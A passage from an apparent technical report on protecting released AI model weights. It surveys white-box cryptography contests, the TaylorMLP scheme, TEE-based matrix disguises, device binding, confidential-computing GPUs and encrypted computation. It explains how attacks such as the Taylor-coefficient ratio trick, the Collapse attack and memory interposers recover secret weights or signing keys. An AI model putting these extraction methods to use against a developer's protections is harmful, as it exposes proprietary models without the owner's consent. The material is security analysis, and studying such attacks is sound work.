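| SSTIC challenge, 2012 | DES, tables not scrambled | 16 |
| Klinec's implementation, 2013 | AES | About 500 |

The Wyseur challenge had gone unsolved for five years. The new attack solved it in less than an hour, including the download. For Klinec's program, recording and analysis together took less than four minutes on a laptop.

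The scrambling failed because designers scramble only four bits at a time to save space, which leaves a statistical trace of the original value. Sometimes the trace was inverted. For bits of Klinec's program where the correct key byte did not rank first among the 256 candidates, it very often ranked last, which identifies it just as well.

The attack needs the cipher's real inputs or outputs. It fails on a program that accepts only scrambled inputs and returns scrambled outputs, but such a program no longer computes standard AES. Contestants who faced one in 2013 converted it from encryption to decryption without finding the key. The researchers eventually recovered the key with a different attack, after laboriously untangling the code.

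Public contests have since let designers submit programs without explaining them. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) reports that attackers broke all 94 AES programs entered in 2017, 86% of them within a day. According to the WhibOx contest organisers (2019), none lasted more than 28 days. The 2019 contest drew 27 entries, and three remained unbroken at the end.

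Goubin and colleagues then broke those three. The designers had split each sensitive bit into several random pieces, so that no single value in memory revealed anything. An attacker checking every set of five values among 1,000 recorded ones would have to test about 2^43 combinations. But to multiply two split values, a program has to multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other. An attacker who records which numbers the program multiplies together can therefore tell which pieces belong together, and the work grows in proportion to the number of recorded values instead of its fifth power.

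The WhibOx contest (2024) asked for programs that produce digital signatures without revealing the signing key. The most successful attackers, mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, broke 46 entries. Their final score was 224.03, the same as the best design's. Under the 2019 rules, an attacker receives the score of the program they break, so the winning design was probably broken too.

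### TaylorMLP: slower weights instead of secret ones

TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, disguises a language model's feed-forward networks with ordinary calculus. Part of such a network computes

y = W·Act(z + b) + c,

where z is a number from the previous step, W is a weight, b and c are biases, and Act is a smooth function. The developer keeps W and b secret and publishes the coefficients of a Taylor series, a polynomial that closely matches the function near a chosen point z₀:

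Θₙ = W·Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b)/n!

Here Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of Act, and c is added to Θ₀. The user computes Θ₀ + Θ₁(z − z₀) + Θ₂(z − z₀)² and so on. The extra terms make the model up to eight times slower. This slowdown is intentional, since it discourages large-scale abuse and lets the developer offer authorised users a faster version.

TaylorMLP's designers tested its accuracy and speed but did not define security formally. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, propose three games for schemes of this kind:

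| Game | What the attacker gets | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | The released weights | By producing weights close to the originals |
| Efficient inference | The released weights and an input | By finding the model's answer with less computation than the released version needs |
| Indistinguishability | Two sets of original weights trained on the same data, and the released version of one | By telling which set it came from |

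Yang and colleagues regard passing the first game as only a minimum requirement for security, because a scheme can pass it and still allow attacks that don't need the original weights.

The third game looks too hard for any usable scheme to pass. It is modeled on the encryption game in which an attacker must tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. But a released model, unlike a ciphertext, can be run. Because training is partly random, the two original models will usually give different answers to some inputs, so the attacker can try a few inputs and see which original's answers the released model's are closer to. Indistinguishability obfuscation avoids this problem by comparing only programs that compute the same function.

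TaylorMLP fails the first game. Each coefficient contains the same unknown W, so dividing one coefficient by another cancels it and leaves an equation in b alone. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that Act(u) = u³, W = 5 and z₀ + b = 2. The first two derivatives of u³ are 3u² and 6u, so the developer publishes

Θ₁ = 5 × 12 = 60 and Θ₂ = 5 × 12/2 = 30.

The attacker knows that Θ₁/(2Θ₂) must equal 3u²/6u, which is u/2. The published numbers give 60/60 = 1, so u is 2. Subtracting the published z₀ from u gives b, and W is 60/12 = 5. Real models use more complicated functions, so the attacker solves the equation numerically.

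Yang and colleagues tested this on six models with up to 13 billion weights. They recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of their true values. The few failures came from rounding errors. In the largest model, Llama-2-13B, TaylorMLP had disguised only about 2.8 billion weights. The recovery took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, and renting a similar machine would have cost about $0.22.

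They conclude that TaylorMLP also fails the other two games. Their proof for efficient inference assumes that recovering the weights and running the model once takes less time than a single slow run. Spending ten minutes on recovery would not save time on one short question, but it would for someone who plans to use the model thousands of times, the kind of user the slowdown was meant to deter.

### Splitting the work between a TEE and an ordinary processor

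A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, meant to stop the device's owner from reading its contents. Running a whole language model inside one would hide the weights, but the TEEs in phones and many computers are too small and slow. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that trusted applications have about 10 megabytes of secure memory.

Designers therefore have the TEE perform light operations, such as the softmax, while an ordinary GPU multiplies the large matrices that hold most of the weights. The owner can read everything on the GPU, so the TEE disguises the matrices before sending them to the GPU and then corrects the results.

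NNSplitter changes a small number of a model's weights and stores their positions and original values in the TEE. In one image classifier, it changes 275 of more than 11 million weights and leaves the rest readable. It chooses the changes so that accuracy falls to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Other schemes disguise every weight by shuffling the columns of each matrix and multiplying each column by a secret number. Suppose a matrix has the columns (3, 4) and (2, −1). The TEE doubles the first, multiplies the second by five and swaps them:

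| Matrix | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's weights | (3, 4) | (2, −1) |
| Disguised weights on the GPU | (10, −5) | (6, 8) |
| Public base model | (3.1, 3.9) | (1.9, −1.1) |

If the input is (1, 1), the GPU returns (5, 14). The TEE divides these by 5 and 2 respectively, then swaps them to get (7, 1), the correct answer. This takes the TEE far less work than multiplying the matrices itself.

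However, multiplying a column by a number doesn't change its direction, and swapping columns changes only their order. An attacker who knows which public model the developer started from can therefore match the released columns to that base model's columns by comparing directions. The cosine of the angle between two columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The released column (10, −5) has a cosine of 0.21 with the base model's first column and 0.998 with its second, so the attacker knows it belongs second. Shrinking it to the length of the base model's second column gives (1.96, −0.98), which is closer to the developer's (2, −1) than the base model's column is.

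Designers have also masked the weight matrix by adding numbers to it. A sparse mask, as in NNSplitter, changes only a few entries, so it barely changes a column's direction. A low-rank mask changes every entry, but all the changes are combinations of a few secret vectors. If the columns have 768 entries and the mask uses two secret vectors, it leaves 766 of the 768 dimensions unchanged.

Combining the tricks does not remove these weaknesses. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, prove that any efficient combination of the four can be rewritten as

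(W + S + L)·D·Π,

where S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D scales the columns and Π reorders them. An attack on this one form therefore covers them all.

Their attack, Collapse, exploits a precaution in some schemes, which change their secrets every few rounds so that an attacker can't collect many observations under one key. Each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same matrix, and Collapse needs four. It first matches columns across copies by testing for linear dependence, since two groups of columns made from the same originals span fewer dimensions than groups made from different ones. It then compares the matched copies to find the secret vectors of the low-rank mask, and subtracts the mask. Next, it uses the public base model to restore the order and lengths of the columns and to replace entries that look altered. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the result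 on examples labelled by querying the protected model, using at most 1% as many as the developer trained on.

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested Collapse on five published disguises and on the full combination. They used four models, with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights, in ten pairings of a model and a classification task.

| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
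| Disguised weights, used as they are | 40–41% |
| Public base model | 62.5% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse | 90.0–90.6% |
| Developer's original weights | 91.1% |

The copies made with Collapse were about 1.45 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.46 times for an attacker with the original weights. The baseline is weak because the black-box attacker also had only the small set of examples. Someone with the device at home could query it many more times and would probably do better than 62.5%. The comparison shows how much the disguised weights help an attacker who has little data.

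The TEE could use a much stronger mask by adding an independent random number to every weight, giving W + R, and subtracting the effect of R from each result. But R would be as large as W and have no structure, so calculating its effect would take as much work as the original multiplication. When the input and the weight matrix are each 768 by 768, that is about 453 million multiplications, compared with about 2.4 million for a low-rank mask with two secret vectors. The low-rank mask takes less work to remove because it has structure, and Collapse exploits that structure.

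Zhou, Li and colleagues propose a new disguise in which each visible column is a mixture of two original ones, with the rows mixed as well. Collapse did no better against it, on average, than the black-box baseline. They tested only the existing attack, with the same settings and without adapting it to the new disguise, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general. With one image model, Collapse reached 53%, well below the 68% that an attacker could get by ignoring the disguised weights. This shows that the attack was not working properly. Many defences against adversarial inputs had the same effect on existing attacks until someone adapted the attacks to them.

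The protection is also slow. In a prototype, one block of a small language model took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise and 923 with an older scheme. The GPU's calculations took less than 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and nearly all the rest was spent disguising data, moving it and correcting the results. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so a better implementation could be considerably faster.

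A recent scheme, *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), hides the filters of an image model by subtracting a secret combination of random filters from them. The paper reports that the best existing attacks then do no better than guessing. However, the efficient version subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer, which makes it another low-rank mask. Subtracting one disguised filter from another cancels the mask and leaves the difference between the two originals, with only its channels shuffled.

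### Binding a program to a device

Device binding makes a program work only with help from a particular chip. It is meant to prevent code lifting, in which an attacker copies the whole program with its key inside. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues, 2020) found that binding also changes what is theoretically possible.

The first construction is a cipher that no white-box method can protect. Before encrypting a message, the cipher checks whether the message is a program. If so, it runs that program on a series of test messages and compares the results with its own. If they all match, it adds its secret key to the output. Anyone who holds a working version of the cipher can therefore submit that version's code as the message and read the key, as in the impossibility proof of Barak and colleagues. Someone who can only send queries has no such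 program to submit.

The attack fails if the program is bound to a chip, because the copied file can't encrypt anything by itself and so doesn't pass the test. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers shows that any cipher that meets the standard definition of security can have a protected, device-bound version if indistinguishability obfuscation exists and the chip can compute a secret pseudorandom function. The program uses a new key for each message and can derive it only with a fresh value from the chip.

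Alpirez Bock and colleagues caution that the two results don't fit together exactly, and they only speculate that device-bound programs will be easier to protect in practice. This kind of obfuscation is also far too slow to use. Their main application is phone payment, where the attacker is malicious software that sees a limited number of the chip's values, whereas someone who downloads a protected AI model usually owns the chip too and can get as many values from it as it will produce. Binding a model to the chip could stop that person from passing on a working copy, but not from using their own copy however they liked.

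### Confidential computing and attacks on its hardware

Recent data-centre GPUs, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, can run a whole model in a protected mode, so its matrices don't need to be disguised. Zhou, Li and colleagues exclude these GPUs from their analysis. The GPU works with a TEE on the machine's main processor, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. Benchmarks from 2024 on a Hopper GPU found that the protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%.

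A developer can use such a machine without trusting its owner. The hardware signs a report, called an attestation, identifying the chip and the software running on it. The developer checks the signature and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights. This protection depends on keeping the hardware's signing keys secret. An attacker who steals one can sign a false report, receive the decryption key on an unprotected machine and read the weights there.

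Researchers did this kind of damage in 2025 with cheap equipment. The three attacks below all place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the main processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | Approximate cost | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | $50 | Redirects protected memory to places the attacker controls |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted memory traffic and extracts a signing key |
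| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Does the same on newer machines, and undermines Nvidia's protected GPUs |

The attacks work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which lets an attacker who watches the memory recognise repeated values. Encrypting the data differently each time would prevent this but make memory slower. Intel and AMD do not promise that their TEEs will prevent attacks that require physical access.

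The attacker needs to open the machine, fit the interposer and control the operating system. A cloud company can make this hard for outsiders with guards and locked racks, but a customer who runs the protected model on their own servers already has all the access required. TEEs therefore protect weights best when the machine belongs to someone the developer has reason to trust, though the model is then closer to a hosted service than to a public release.

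### Computing on encrypted weights

Two cryptographic methods do not require trusting a chip. Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Given encryptions of 2 and 3, anyone can produce an encryption of their sum, 5, or their product, 6, but only the holder of the secret key can read the result.

A developer could publish encrypted weights and let users run the model on them, which would produce encrypted answers. The key that decrypts an answer would also decrypt the weights, so the developer couldn't give it to users and would have to decrypt every answer for them. A dishonest user could send in an encrypted weight and pretend it was an answer, so the developer would also need proof that the user had run the model.

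Secure multiparty computation splits each secret weight into pieces held by different parties. For example, the developer can split a weight of 7 into 58 and 50, which add up to 7 if we subtract 101 whenever a total reaches 101. Each piece alone is a random number and reveals nothing about the weight. To multiply the weight by 3, each party multiplies its own piece, getting 73 and 49, which add up to 21 under the same rule. Steps such as the softmax are harder, because the parties have to exchange messages to compute them. Anyone who collected all the pieces could add them up and read the weights, so at least one piece has to stay with somebody other than the user.

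Both methods rely on well-studied security assumptions, unlike TaylorMLP or the disguised matrices. If the assumptions hold and the parties follow the protocol, each side learns only what it can work out from its own data and the answers. An attacker can still distill the model or find adversarial inputs, since both require only the model's answers.

The main obstacle is the time and computing resources required, which Yang and colleagues put at orders of magnitude above those of ordinary inference, too much for running large language models at scale or in real time. PUMA, one of the systems they cite, took about five minutes in 2023 to generate a single token with a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. At that speed, a 300-token reply would take 25 hours.

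Faster methods would still require the developer, or someone acting for it, to take part in every use. That would let the developer count queries and cut off a customer. But these methods usually hide the user's prompt as well as the weights, so any filter would have to run inside the encrypted computation, with the same high overhead as the rest of the model.
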